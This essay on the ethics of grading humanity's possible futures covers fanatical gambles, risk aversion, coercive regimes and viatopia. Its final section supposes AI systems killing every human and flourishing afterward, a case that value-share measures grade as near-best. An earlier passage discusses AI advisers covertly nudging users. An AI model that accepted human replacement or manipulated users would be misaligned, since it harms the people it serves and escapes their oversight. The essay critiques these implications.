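Strict fanaticism is the view that no chance is too small if the prize is large enough, but the finite size of the reachable universe limits how large the prize can be. On a linear view, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is therefore better than a chance of less than one in 10^22 of the best feasible future, though that threshold is much too low to be reassuring.

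### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

A theory that refuses every gamble of this kind faces problems, even though refusing this one looks easy. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers 100 years at 99.8%, then 1,000 years at 99.7%. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes it slightly less likely. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

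A theory that counts every swap as an improvement, and the whole series too, is fanatical, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's term. A theory that doesn't count some swap as an improvement is what they call "timid", because at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. The only other option is to count every swap as an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the rule that a chain of improvements must end somewhere better than it began.

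They show how strange timidity is with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Under a timid theory, a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, might be no better. They then improve the raffle in small steps. In the first step, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred the rescue partly fails and saves 999. In the next step, it saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the rescue partly fails. Each step seems clearly better than the last, because a winning ticket almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 steps, a failed rescue saves nobody. The raffle then offers a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives, which is no better than the original raffle under the timid theory.

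This argument is strong against timid theories in general, but weaker against someone who only wants to keep common-sense utopia. Starting from one star, 22 tenfold swaps would fill the reachable universe, and the chance of success would still be about 98%. A person could accept all 22 and still refuse the 0.001% gamble. To get down to 0.001% in steps that each cut the chance by a thousandth, the devil would need about 11,500 swaps, and each could add only 0.44% more stars. Turning those down isn't obviously timid. Refusing one gamble in a finite universe is therefore easier than finding a general theory that handles every gamble well.

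### Wilkinson's defence and the distant galaxies

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. People who reject it must turn down attractive trades, as in the devil's offers. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings will depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. And they will often fail to rank gambles the way they know they would if they learned more.

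Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about remote events. Suppose one plan has a tiny chance of creating some good lives, and another has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second plan seems obviously better. Now suppose that a galaxy we can't reach will contain as many good lives as the first plan might create, but only if the second plan would succeed, and always in that case. The first plan now gives a slightly higher chance that a modest number of people exist somewhere, while the second gives a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger number. A timid theory can therefore deny that the second plan is better, even though neither plan affects the distant galaxy.

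Russell doesn't find this persuasive. The argument seems to rest on separability, the principle that adding the same distant lives to both options never changes which is better. Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, separability leads to a contradiction.

The proof uses a lottery, W, that flips a coin until it lands heads. W creates 2 happy lives if the coin lands heads on the first flip, 4 if it first does so on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds as W, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that W here and another W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there.

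Russell then links the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each still has the right odds. But however the coins land, X and Y together create twice as many lives as W, just as two copies of W do. So separability implies that two copies of W are better than something that always has the same result.

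This removes a general principle that seemed to support fanaticism, but the particular cases remain. It still seems odd that which plan is better should depend on a galaxy we can't reach. Russell finds that restricted versions of separability can support fanaticism again when combined with stronger assumptions. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. If the prizes in W are amounts of value, its expected value is infinite, so W is better than any prize it could yield. Suppose there are two independent copies of W. Whatever prize the second yields, you would rather have the first, but you can't conclude that the first is better, because they are the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory must either accept something like this or give up an even more compelling principle, that an option is at least as good as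 another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

The problem gets worse if the best future could be infinitely good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can spend their resources on an extremely good but finite utopia, or on research into infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably put nearly everything into the research and continue even as it kept failing, because they could never be completely certain that infinite value was impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale couldn't grade the finite utopia properly, because any chance of an infinitely good future would be better than a guaranteed utopia.

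### What a ceiling on value costs

The most natural way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has a ceiling. If no future can be more than 1,000 times as good as common-sense utopia, then a 0.001% chance of the best one is worth at most 1% of the guarantee, so the guarantee is far better. But such a view's verdicts depend on distant aliens, and it has to be extremely cautious near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this caution with two bets on the same coin flip. The first pays 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years are already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first bet is better.

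A ceiling on value doesn't stop very small chances from deciding the ranking either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report that the past was equally good but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true, as it almost certainly is. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already near the ceiling, so the benefits to everyone add almost nothing. The second policy can therefore rank higher, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

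The greater danger is that value may have a ceiling but no floor, in which case tiny chances of an enormous evil could dominate expected value even though tiny chances of an enormous good could not. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi work out that if a hell's badness is proportional to its size, one that used all 10^22 stars would be about 10^22 times as bad as one that used a single star. If common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, even about a one in 10^22 chance of the larger hell could then make humanity's survival worse than extinction in expectation.

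Being confident that value has a ceiling may not be enough to avoid fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory is right and applies expected utility to that uncertainty too. If this person respects any ranking on which all the theories agree, their overall scale must be a weighted sum of the scales of the theories they take seriously. The sum has no upper limit if any one of those scales has none.

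Suppose the linear theory gets a weight of only 1%, and both theories agree on how much better common-sense utopia is than extinction. The 0.001% gamble is still worth about 9 × 10^14 times as much as the guarantee. Acting only on the theory one finds most likely avoids this result, but then a theory one considers 49% likely may have no influence. Beckstead and Thomas think it reasonable to treat the gamble's advantage as an objection to using expected utility to handle moral uncertainty.

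### Ignoring very small chances

Another reply is to treat chances below some threshold as zero. The simple form of this rule fails because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into a huge number of tiny chances, one for each slightly different way those years could unfold, and the rule would ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the extremes of a gamble. If the total probability of the best and worst results is below the threshold, those results count only as tie-breakers. Their example of a threshold is 0.00001, which happens to match the 0.001% in MacAskill and Moorhouse's choice. A 0.0009% chance of the near-best future would then lose to common-sense utopia. But at 0.0011% the gamble would again rank enormously higher on a linear view, and anyone who objects to the gamble at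 0.0009% will also object to it at 0.0011%. Near the threshold, the rule also ranks a chance of creating one life above a chance of creating 10^80 lives, even when the second chance is only a few trillionths of a percent smaller.

The threshold could be vague, like people's sense of which long shots are silly. But raising it far enough to exclude every objectionable gamble would also exclude sensible precautions. Russell gives the example of Kayla, whose cough is probably from an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday because there is a small chance that she has COVID and could infect her grandfather. This seems right even though her sacrifice is probably pointless.

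### Risk aversion, and when it favours extinction

People who refuse the gamble may simply dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows for this. Beckstead and Thomas call it the best-defended alternative to expected utility theory. To value a gamble, it starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. Expected value uses the chance itself as the weight, while a cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as its square.

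A cautious person who squares the chance of success gives a 2% chance of the best feasible future a weight of only 0.0004. For that person, a guaranteed future with 2% of the best one's value is 50 times as good as the lottery that is meant to match it. The lottery would need about a 14% chance of success to be equally good, so it would give the future a grade of 0.14, although the future has only 0.02 of the best one's value.

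But caution alone doesn't make common-sense utopia the better choice on a linear view. Squaring 0.00001 gives a weight of 10^-10, and the gamble is still worth about 9 × 10^11 times as much as the guarantee. Beckstead and Thomas show more generally that, as long as value has no upper limit, a large enough prize makes up for any positive weight, however small.

Caution makes more difference in ordinary cases. Greaves defines existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, but lets anyone who prefers another way of evaluating uncertain prospects substitute it throughout. In the earlier example with four AI futures, the expected share forgone was 69.4%. With squared chances it rises to 80%. The order of priorities changes too:

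| Change to the four futures | Gain in expected value | Gain in risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction becomes impossible | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| The comfortable future improves from 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

So a cautious person would put preventing extinction first, while someone who maximised expected value would very slightly prefer to improve the comfortable future. Greaves's flexibility is useful, but it lets two people who agree about every probability and value report different losses. Anyone publishing a figure would have to state their attitude to risk as well as their theory of value.

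Extinction was the worst of those four futures. If a worse future is possible, extinction can look like the safe option, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that risk aversion can then favour it. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, and that survival brings a 99% chance of a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −50. The expected value of survival is 0.49, which is well above extinction. A risk-averse rule that squares the chance of the good future gives that future a weight of 0.9801 and the terrible one the remaining 0.0199. Survival is then worth about −0.015, slightly worse than extinction.

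This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hoped that caution would always protect humanity. But in this example caution roughly doubles the weight of the terrible future, which reverses the ranking only because the numbers were already fairly close. Halving the chance of the terrible future would raise the risk-weighted value of survival to 0.49. A cautious person therefore has a strong reason to work on preventing terrible futures, and even if a theory ranks extinction above survival, that doesn't make it permissible to cause extinction.

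### Ranking a gamble and taking it

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same distinction about their own choice, so someone can hold a linear view and still accept a rule against fanatical gambles. The series doesn't assume consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right or wrong depends only on the value of its outcomes. It allows for special obligations to people alive today and limits on what anyone may do for the sake of a better future.

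A rule against taking such gambles answers the charge that the measure tells people to risk everyone's lives, but it doesn't make the ranking more believable. Suppose a natural process will settle humanity's future and nobody can influence it. On a linear view, we should hope for a process with a 99.999% chance of killing everyone and a 0.001% chance of producing the best future over one that guarantees common-sense utopia. The rule doesn't apply here, because nobody is choosing. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there is something intuitively wrong with valuing small chances of grand futures so highly, and they treat this as a reason to consider bounded views.

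Rules against gambling with other people's lives also don't cover every long shot. Harris, in *Summary*, introduces Wilkinson's paper with a choice about how to donate £1,500. One charity distributes mosquito nets, and the donation will very probably save a life. The other wants to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue far into the future. Its project is probably physically impossible, but suppose it has a much higher expected value. A donor who chooses the second charity doesn't put anyone in danger or break a promise. If they have no other reason to favour the nets, their choice will depend on the ranking of outcomes.

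In the 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Moorhouse whether aiming at near-best futures was itself a long shot. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small island. The reader preferred to think of society as the ship and to keep improving it, since by the series' own account the ship will probably miss the island. The reader also asked whether the case for aiming at the island resembled fanaticism, in which a huge payoff makes up for likely failure.

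Moorhouse separated two worries. The first was that the plan most likely to produce a great future might have a lower expected value than other plans, for example if it gave power to a few people in the hope that they would use it well. Moorhouse found this plausible, but didn't think anyone believed that people should always maximise the chance of greatness. Favouring actions that make great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for finding high expected value. The second worry was that the plan with the highest expected value might have only a small chance of success and usually end badly. Moorhouse sympathised with this too, and replied that such a plan need not be the right one.

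Three plans with invented numbers show how these standards can come apart:

| Plan | Chance of a future worth 0.95 | Result otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one group all the power | 45% | Tyranny worth −0.5 | 0.15 |
| Stake everything on an untested technology | 40% | Extinction | 0.38 |
| Improve institutions step by step | 5% | A decent world worth 0.30 | 0.33 |

The first plan has the best chance of greatness and the second has the highest expected value. But many people would think only the third is right, because it doesn't impose a large chance of tyranny or extinction on everyone else.

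Moorhouse hoped that aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones would lead to similar choices in practice, since concentrated power looks bad for both. The reader cited the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome. Moorhouse's hope is reasonable for many present choices, but we still need an answer for cases where the two aims conflict.

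Ranking can't be fully separated from acting, because the measure is meant to guide priorities, and choosing a career or what to fund is a kind of action. MacAskill uses the measure to compare work on survival with work on better futures, and says that better estimates would be valuable for setting priorities. A moral rule can overrule the measure when a plan endangers people, but there may be no such rule when all the options are permissible, as with the donation. A linear grade can then favor giving the money to a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

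As a safeguard, MacAskill doesn't recommend abandoning common sense, especially where abstract arguments support doing something that seems wrong or harmful. That is sensible, but it means people must rely on judgement from outside the measure in some of the cases where options' scores differ most. A funder can at least check whether a project still ranks first when its least likely success is left out of the calculation. If it doesn't, the funder should say that the case for the project depends on an unlikely success.

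## A government that overrides people to reach a better future

Critics fear that a government could rank its options by the share of future value lost and use that measure to justify forcing everyone else to take part in a long shot, whereas a donor who backs one risks only their own money.

In Strong World Government, a contrasting case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups can build biological weapons able to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments could unite under a single authority, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But this authority would also bring lasting authoritarian control and leave less variety in cultures and moral views. Civilisation would be worth 5% less at every later time.

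Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He once wrote that for risk-neutral total utilitarians, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". A loss of 5% is much too small to be an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't count under maxipok, and anyone who follows the rule should support the world government.

Under the graded measure, it does count. If a surviving free civilisation is worth 1, refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, so refusing is better.

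That result depends on the numbers, though. If the risk from bioterrorism were 6%, refusing would be worth only 0.94, and the world government would score higher. It would also score higher if authoritarian control had less than a one in five chance of being permanent and would otherwise fade quickly, because the expected loss would then be below 1%.

MacAskill and Assadi therefore need to explain how a political arrangement could last almost forever, when none has so far. They suggest that AI systems enforcing a constitution could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their goals against the originals. They also suggest that groups that settle distant stars might be able to hold them against much stronger attackers, because the distances are enormous and defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. They think a lock-in of some such kind this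 century is at least as likely as extinction. This is all speculative, but the case needs only a moderate chance of permanence.

A defender of maxipok can repeat Cotton-Barratt's point that it is only a rule of thumb, so one invented exception doesn't refute it. If authoritarian control destroyed most of the future's value, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and maxipok might then count against the world government too. MacAskill and Assadi's example works because the loss is too small to count under maxipok but large enough to outweigh a 1% risk.

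### The case in reverse

Suppose that a contented population faces a 20% risk of extinction and that its future, if it survives, will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. A regime then takes power, makes people give most of their resources to projects that its advisers consider more valuable, and bans any party that wants to restore the old way of life. This raises the value of the future, if the population survives, from 10% to 15%, but it also provokes conflicts that raise the risk of extinction to 21%. The expected value is now 0.79 × 0.15 = 0.1185, nearly 50% higher.

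| Case | Value if people stay free | Value under the new government | Option with the lower extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong World Government | 0.99 | 0.95 | New government |
| The same, with a 6% risk | 0.94 | 0.95 | New government |
| Regime over contented people | 0.08 | 0.1185 | Staying free |

(In the first two rows, 1 is the value of a free civilisation that survives. In the last row, it is the value of the best feasible future.)

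Someone who only wanted to minimise extinction risk would reject this regime, so in this case the cruder rule protects freedom that the graded measure leaves unprotected. The regime could add 26 percentage points of extinction risk and still score higher on the graded measure than leaving people alone. With eight billion people alive, each of those points means 80 million more expected deaths.

Counting the misery of the regime's subjects barely changes the grade, because on a linear view even ten billion ruined lives are a negligible share of all the lives that could follow.

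The paternalism objection is that this grading treats people who lack nothing they want as living in a catastrophe, which others may then correct. How well the objection fits depends on where the extra five points come from. If the contented people own digital minds that suffer, the regime is protecting victims, and the owners' contentment no more excuses them than a slaveholder's would. If the regime takes their resources to create happy people around other stars, it is sacrificing them for the benefit of others, which may be worse than paternalism but is a different wrong. The regime is paternalistic in the strict sense when it overrides people for their own good, for example by deciding that their easy lives contain too little achievement and making them live differently.

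The grade rises from 10% to 15% in all these situations, so a government that published only the grade would not tell its citizens who the change is for, which is what they most need to know.

### Popper, Berlin and Gaus on governing by an ideal

Political philosophers warned against this kind of government long before anyone graded futures by their value. Karl Popper's 1947 address *Utopia and Violence* starts with the harmless-sounding argument it warns against, which is that an action is rational only in relation to some end, so a rational politician must first decide what the ideal society is and then plan a route to it.

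Popper thinks this reasoning leads to violence. Planners can't show scientifically which ideal is right, so those with different ideals are like believers in different religions, and they have to crush the rivals they can't convert. Reaching an ideal also takes a long time, and people's ideas change along the way. If the goal changes too, earlier sacrifices may turn out to have led away from the new one. Planners can keep the goal fixed only by suppressing criticism.

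He would have governments fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease, and leave happiness to people's private efforts. People agree much more easily about evils, because anyone can meet those who suffer from them. He argues that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones, however numerous or happy they would be. Every generation is transient, so the same argument would justify sacrificing each one to the next.

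Part of this objection does not apply to the graded measure. The measure defines the best feasible future by a percentile and gives no blueprint for it, so two people can use the scale without agreeing on what the top of it looks like. But the measure does allow the trade that Popper forbids, in which enough happiness later makes up for misery now. In the reversed case, a government following the measure would make that trade, while one following Popper's rule would leave the contented people alone because they have no miseries to relieve.

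His rule doesn't settle the case of Strong World Government so easily. Bioterrorism is a concrete evil, and Popper saw no reason why an international police force couldn't succeed against aggression between nations. He would presumably object to the plan's authoritarian control, not its ambition. Taken strictly, the rule also gives a government little reason to prevent a harm that will arrive in 300 years, because Popper says our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next.

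In passages from his essay on liberty, reproduced in the Open University's free online course *Two concepts of freedom*, Isaiah Berlin traces the slaughter of individuals for great historical ideals to a more specific belief, faith in a "final solution" in which all genuine values fit together. Berlin thought no such arrangement exists. Justice can conflict with generosity, for example, and equality with liberty. People prize the freedom to choose because they face such conflicts. If they were sure a perfect state was within reach, any loss of freedom that brought it closer would seem justified.

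The course points out that Berlin assumes, without argument, that no proof could show that all human goals are compatible. He then relies on experience, which gives little sign that they are. That seems enough for his purpose, since the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to take away people's freedom.

The graded measure can accommodate conflicts of value if each theory gets its own grade. The hedonist and the perfectionist may have different best feasible futures, and nobody has to claim that one world would satisfy both. Berlin's warning applies when a government merges the grades into one number and acts as if it had resolved the conflict. But his pluralism doesn't show that liberty should take priority. If values conflict, people may sometimes have to give up liberty, and Berlin says that social justice is compatible with only a modicum of liberty.

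Gaus, the most recent of these critics, argues in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that philosophers need to change how they pursue perfect theories of justice. The introduction to Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018) explains that a society often has to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal, a dilemma Gaus calls The Choice.

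In his reply to the symposium, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that makes four kinds of decision, about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to a market, a bureaucracy or a vote. That allows 81 arrangements. At present a bureaucracy handles public goods and markets handle everything else, which a certain kind of socialist scores at 50 for justice. The socialist's ideal, which scores 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts everything else to a vote. Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society closer to the ideal, but rich people might control the result, and justice would fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes would move the society away from the ideal but raise justice to 60.

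Scott Page, who studies complex systems, compares this in Cosmos + Taxis to climbing. On Mount Fuji every step towards the summit goes up, but in a rugged mountain range a climber may have to go down first. Page adds that the losses would be only temporary if we knew where the summit was and how high. Gaus thinks we don't know, because we can judge only societies fairly similar to our own. He expects our idea of the ideal to change as we approach it.

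Using the graded measure doesn't commit someone to pursuing the ideal in this example, because a society gets no credit for resembling the ideal. Suppose moving to 40 gives some chance of reaching 100 later, and the society otherwise stays at 40. The move has a higher expected value than a secure 60 only if that chance is above one third. If the ideal is equally likely to be worth 100 or only 40, the chance has to be above two thirds. Doubts like Gaus's therefore make the nearby improvement look better if the calculation includes them, but a government that values the ideal at 100 because its theory implies that number will make the mistake he describes.

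Defenders of Rawls reply that The Choice is often avoidable, because people can work out what a just society would be like by correcting the injustices around them. This is a good answer for societies with obvious injustices, but it helps less in the reversed case, where the contented people see nothing to correct.

### Rights, autonomy and ignorance

As with gambles on everyone's lives, the simplest defence of the measure is that rights limit what a government may do to improve the outcome. This would rule out the regime whatever its score. But few people think that rights are absolute, and most accept quarantine in a deadly epidemic. If rights can be overridden whenever enough value is at stake, the defence fails on a linear view, because the galaxies always contain enough value. Rights would be more secure if they could be overridden only to prevent serious harm to people who exist or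 will exist anyway. That would permit a quarantine but forbid the regime from seizing resources to create more people.

Freedom might also be part of what makes a future good. MacAskill and Assadi account for this in Strong World Government, where they attribute the 5% reduction to lost diversity and increased control. In the reversed case, the regime's score falls below 0.08 if coercion removes about a third of the value the future would otherwise have had. Someone who cares deeply about autonomy could easily think it removes that much.

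This argument works much better against permanent coercion than against temporary coercion. If the regime rules for a century and then restores every freedom, it has taken up a ten-millionth of a future lasting a billion years. Unless the injustice counts for far more than its duration suggests, it barely affects the grade. People who use the measure can still worry that a temporary dictatorship might become permanent. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator holds power for ten years, uses that time to find ways of keeping it for another 20, and then obtains AI that can make the regime permanent. This is a good reason to fear emergency powers, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a tyranny that is certain to end.

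Fair process raises a similar problem. If people choosing their own future counts as just one more value in the total, a regime can outweigh it by producing enough of something else. The regime can't do this if that choice is treated as a right, a condition that any acceptable future has to meet.

Another reply is that nobody knows enough about the best future to impose one. Suppose the regime's vision raises the value of survival to 15% if it is right and lowers it to 5% if it is wrong. With the extra point of extinction risk, the regime has the higher expected value if its chance of being right is above about 51%. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflection, and that those who win total power are worse than a random choice. He gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples.

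This is the strongest reply here because it shows that the regime fails by the measure's own standard. Its weakness is that a regime sure of its vision will put its chance of being right at 95%. Berlin attributed a "deep, serene, unshakeable conviction" to some of history's most merciless tyrants. Ignorance protects people only if institutions stop confident rulers from acting alone, even when those rulers have done the calculation correctly.

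### Whether viatopia is neutral

MacAskill responds to this problem by proposing viatopia as an alternative to committing to one vision now. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines it as a waystation that puts society on track for a near-best future. He compares this approach to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they are going.

MacAskill sets it against utopianism, because past generations were confident about perfect societies that look dreadful today. He also sets it against solving urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, will bring many huge problems at once. Governments will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and a list of urgent problems isn't enough to decide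 which should come first. Popper could answer that people can compare evils without any picture of the best future, but the comparison is harder when one option relieves suffering now and the other reduces a danger later.

The Forethought essay borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The essay adds that a society could steer better if it kept many futures possible, encouraged people to reflect on their values, helped better arguments win over time, and was stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

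Much of the first group is close to neutral, since hedonists, perfectionists and most religious believers would rather avoid a nuclear war. The steering conditions are less neutral. A believer who thinks scripture already gives them the truth may see no benefit in keeping other futures open, and someone who values tradition may not want each generation to argue about it. The contented people in the reversed case don't want anyone to make them more motivated to reflect. So viatopia includes a liberal ideal that people should keep their values open to argument and that nobody should settle the future for everyone else.

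It would be odd for these critics to complain about that. Popper wanted everyone to be able to arrange their own life as far as others' equal rights allow, Berlin wanted basic freedoms for all, and Gaus defended an open society in which people with different ideals hold one another to account. A liberal framework also restricts people much less than a blueprint does, since a believer can still live by scripture and try to persuade others.

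A harder case is a free society that reflects for centuries, hears every argument and chooses to remain at 10%. That society has succeeded if viatopia means having a fair and open process, but it has failed if viatopia means being on track for a near-best future, as the definition says. Someone might then claim a right to put it back on track. Popper objected to treating any social situation as a mere means because it is transient, and his objection applies again here, since viatopia is by definition a waystation. The summary of the Wiblin interview is closer to the process reading, comparing viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of deciding and left the outcome open. That reading answers the paternalism objection much better, but anyone who adopts it must accept that free people may choose a future with a low grade.

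One reader of the essay proposed doing without a shared vision. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm others, and leave the rest to markets. This imposes even less on people. But markets respond to what those with money want, so they would leave the contented world much as it is and might do nothing for digital minds that own nothing.

### What the proposals would do to people

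This work's proposals are milder than a regime that overrides people. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends distributing power over advanced AI so that no single country or company dominates. This would make it harder to override people, since an autocrat with an AI workforce and army would no longer need anyone's consent. MacAskill told Wiblin that he disagrees with the many people worried about existential risk who favour concentrating power to get through the dangerous period.

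He thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than a single country, because any one democracy might become authoritarian but all of them probably wouldn't. If five members each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, all five would do so about once in 3,000 times. But a majority would do so about 6% of the time, and the chances wouldn't be independent if the same AI systems were weakening all five.

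MacAskill and Assadi also propose clauses that would make major treaties expire unless governments renew them, especially treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings. Such clauses are hardly paternalistic, since they limit what the present generation can impose on later ones. But good treaties would also expire unless renewed, including any that protect digital minds from abuse. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space would restrict people who want to settle there now, because others also have a claim to those resources, much as a government might stop the first arrivals from fencing off a common.

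Other items deserve more suspicion. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper for general readers, suggests "promoting better moral worldviews" and influencing which groups control resources when people make critical decisions. Promoting a view by argument is ordinary politics, but shifting control towards groups with better values is more troubling, because somebody has to decide whose values are better, and the groups that lose influence may be content with their own. The summary also says that people who care about the long term should work on any event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by one part in a thousand. Almost any major constitutional choice might pass that test, so would-be reformers would have many decisions to try to correct.

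In the most delicate proposal, MacAskill would like the AI systems that people already ask for advice to have broad prosocial drives and sometimes to nudge users towards what they would want on reflection, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin replied that the idea gives many people the creeps, and that they would like it even less if the developers had very different values from theirs. A nudge is far gentler than the regime's decrees because a user can ignore it. But a contented user didn't ask to be improved, may not notice it happening, and has no vote on it. MacAskill himself says that a handful of AI companies are making these decisions. He could answer much of the objection by insisting that companies publish what their systems encourage and let users turn it off.

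## Everyone alive dies and flourishing AI successors remain

Suppose AI systems kill every human and then build a civilisation of their own. They are conscious, live long and happy lives full of friendship, discovery and art, and spread through the reachable universe. On a total view, this future could lose only 5% of the value that was possible. The killings account for almost none of that loss, because eight billion lives are negligible compared with the number that follow.

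The scale allows this because MacAskill and Moorhouse count the end of humanity as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces it. They also say a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view.

Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as the end of the human species. From an impartial point of view, Greaves argues, humans are special because of their intelligence and high capacity for wellbeing. If other beings with both took over, that "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view". Greaves adds that even a takeover by AI systems that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe, if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

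Neither work predicts successors as good as these. MacAskill expects that AI systems that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation, and suspects that most readers would think it worse than a human one. But anyone who says that an AI takeover is bad for the long-run future has to compare the AI civilisation with a human one, not just argue that some civilisation is better than none.

### Eight billion killings and a near-best grade

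The moral clarity objection is that killing everyone alive is about the worst thing anyone could do, and a measure of catastrophe should make that obvious. This table grades five futures on a total view, assuming the AI civilisation is equally good wherever it appears:

| What happens | People killed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and nothing valuable follows | 8 billion | 0 |
| AI kills everyone and flourishing AI fills the universe | 8 billion | 0.95 |
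| People stop having children, die of old age, and flourishing AI fills the universe | None | 0.95 |
| People keep the solar system and flourishing AI fills the rest | None | 0.95 |
| Common-sense utopia in the solar system, with nothing elsewhere | None | About 10^-22 |

When outcomes are graded by the share of future value lost, a massacre of everyone alive that leaves flourishing AI successors gets the same grade as a peaceful handover to those successors or a universe that humans share with them. A world of a hundred billion happy people gets a far lower grade than the massacre.

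This grading can favour a plan that is more likely to kill everyone. Suppose a government can develop AI slowly, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone and then flourishes, or quickly, with a 25% chance. The future is worth 0.95 if the AI replaces people and 0.30 if people survive. The slow plan has an expected value of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.33. The fast plan has an expected value of 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.46, so it scores higher even though it raises expected deaths from 400 million to 2 billion. A rule against gambling with people's lives would forbid the fast plan, but the plan would still score higher.

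Humanity's successors could also be another species or aliens. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. With both chances at one half, human extinction leaves the region empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements are as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is then worth 75% less than it first appears. A pandemic that killed every person but spared other animals could still leave a good chance of survival as defined in the model.

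If AI catastrophe is graded by the share of future value lost, the death of everyone alive may not count as a catastrophe when flourishing AI successors remain. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe". Similarly, if a pandemic drove humans extinct and another species replaced us in 200 million years, that species would be no comfort to anyone who died in the pandemic.

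### How improving the future comes to count 36 times as much

The same problem affects MacAskill's illustration with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%. Raising Flourishing to 100% gains 36 times as much as removing all risk to survival (0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, against 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). Raising it to just 12.5% gains as much as removing that risk (0.80 × 0.025 = 0.02). If Surviving were 10% and Flourishing 80%, removing the risk would instead gain 36 times as much as raising Flourishing to 100%.

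Those figures compare complete solutions, but MacAskill and Trammell also compare small steps. Cutting the risk by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, raises expected value by 0.0002. Closing a hundredth of the gap in value, from 10% to 10.9%, raises it by 0.0072, again 36 times as much. If each quantity rises by one percentage point instead, the ratio is only 8. They guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out. They conclude that Flourishing deserves at least roughly the same priority as Surviving, a much weaker claim than the 36-to-1 ratio suggests.

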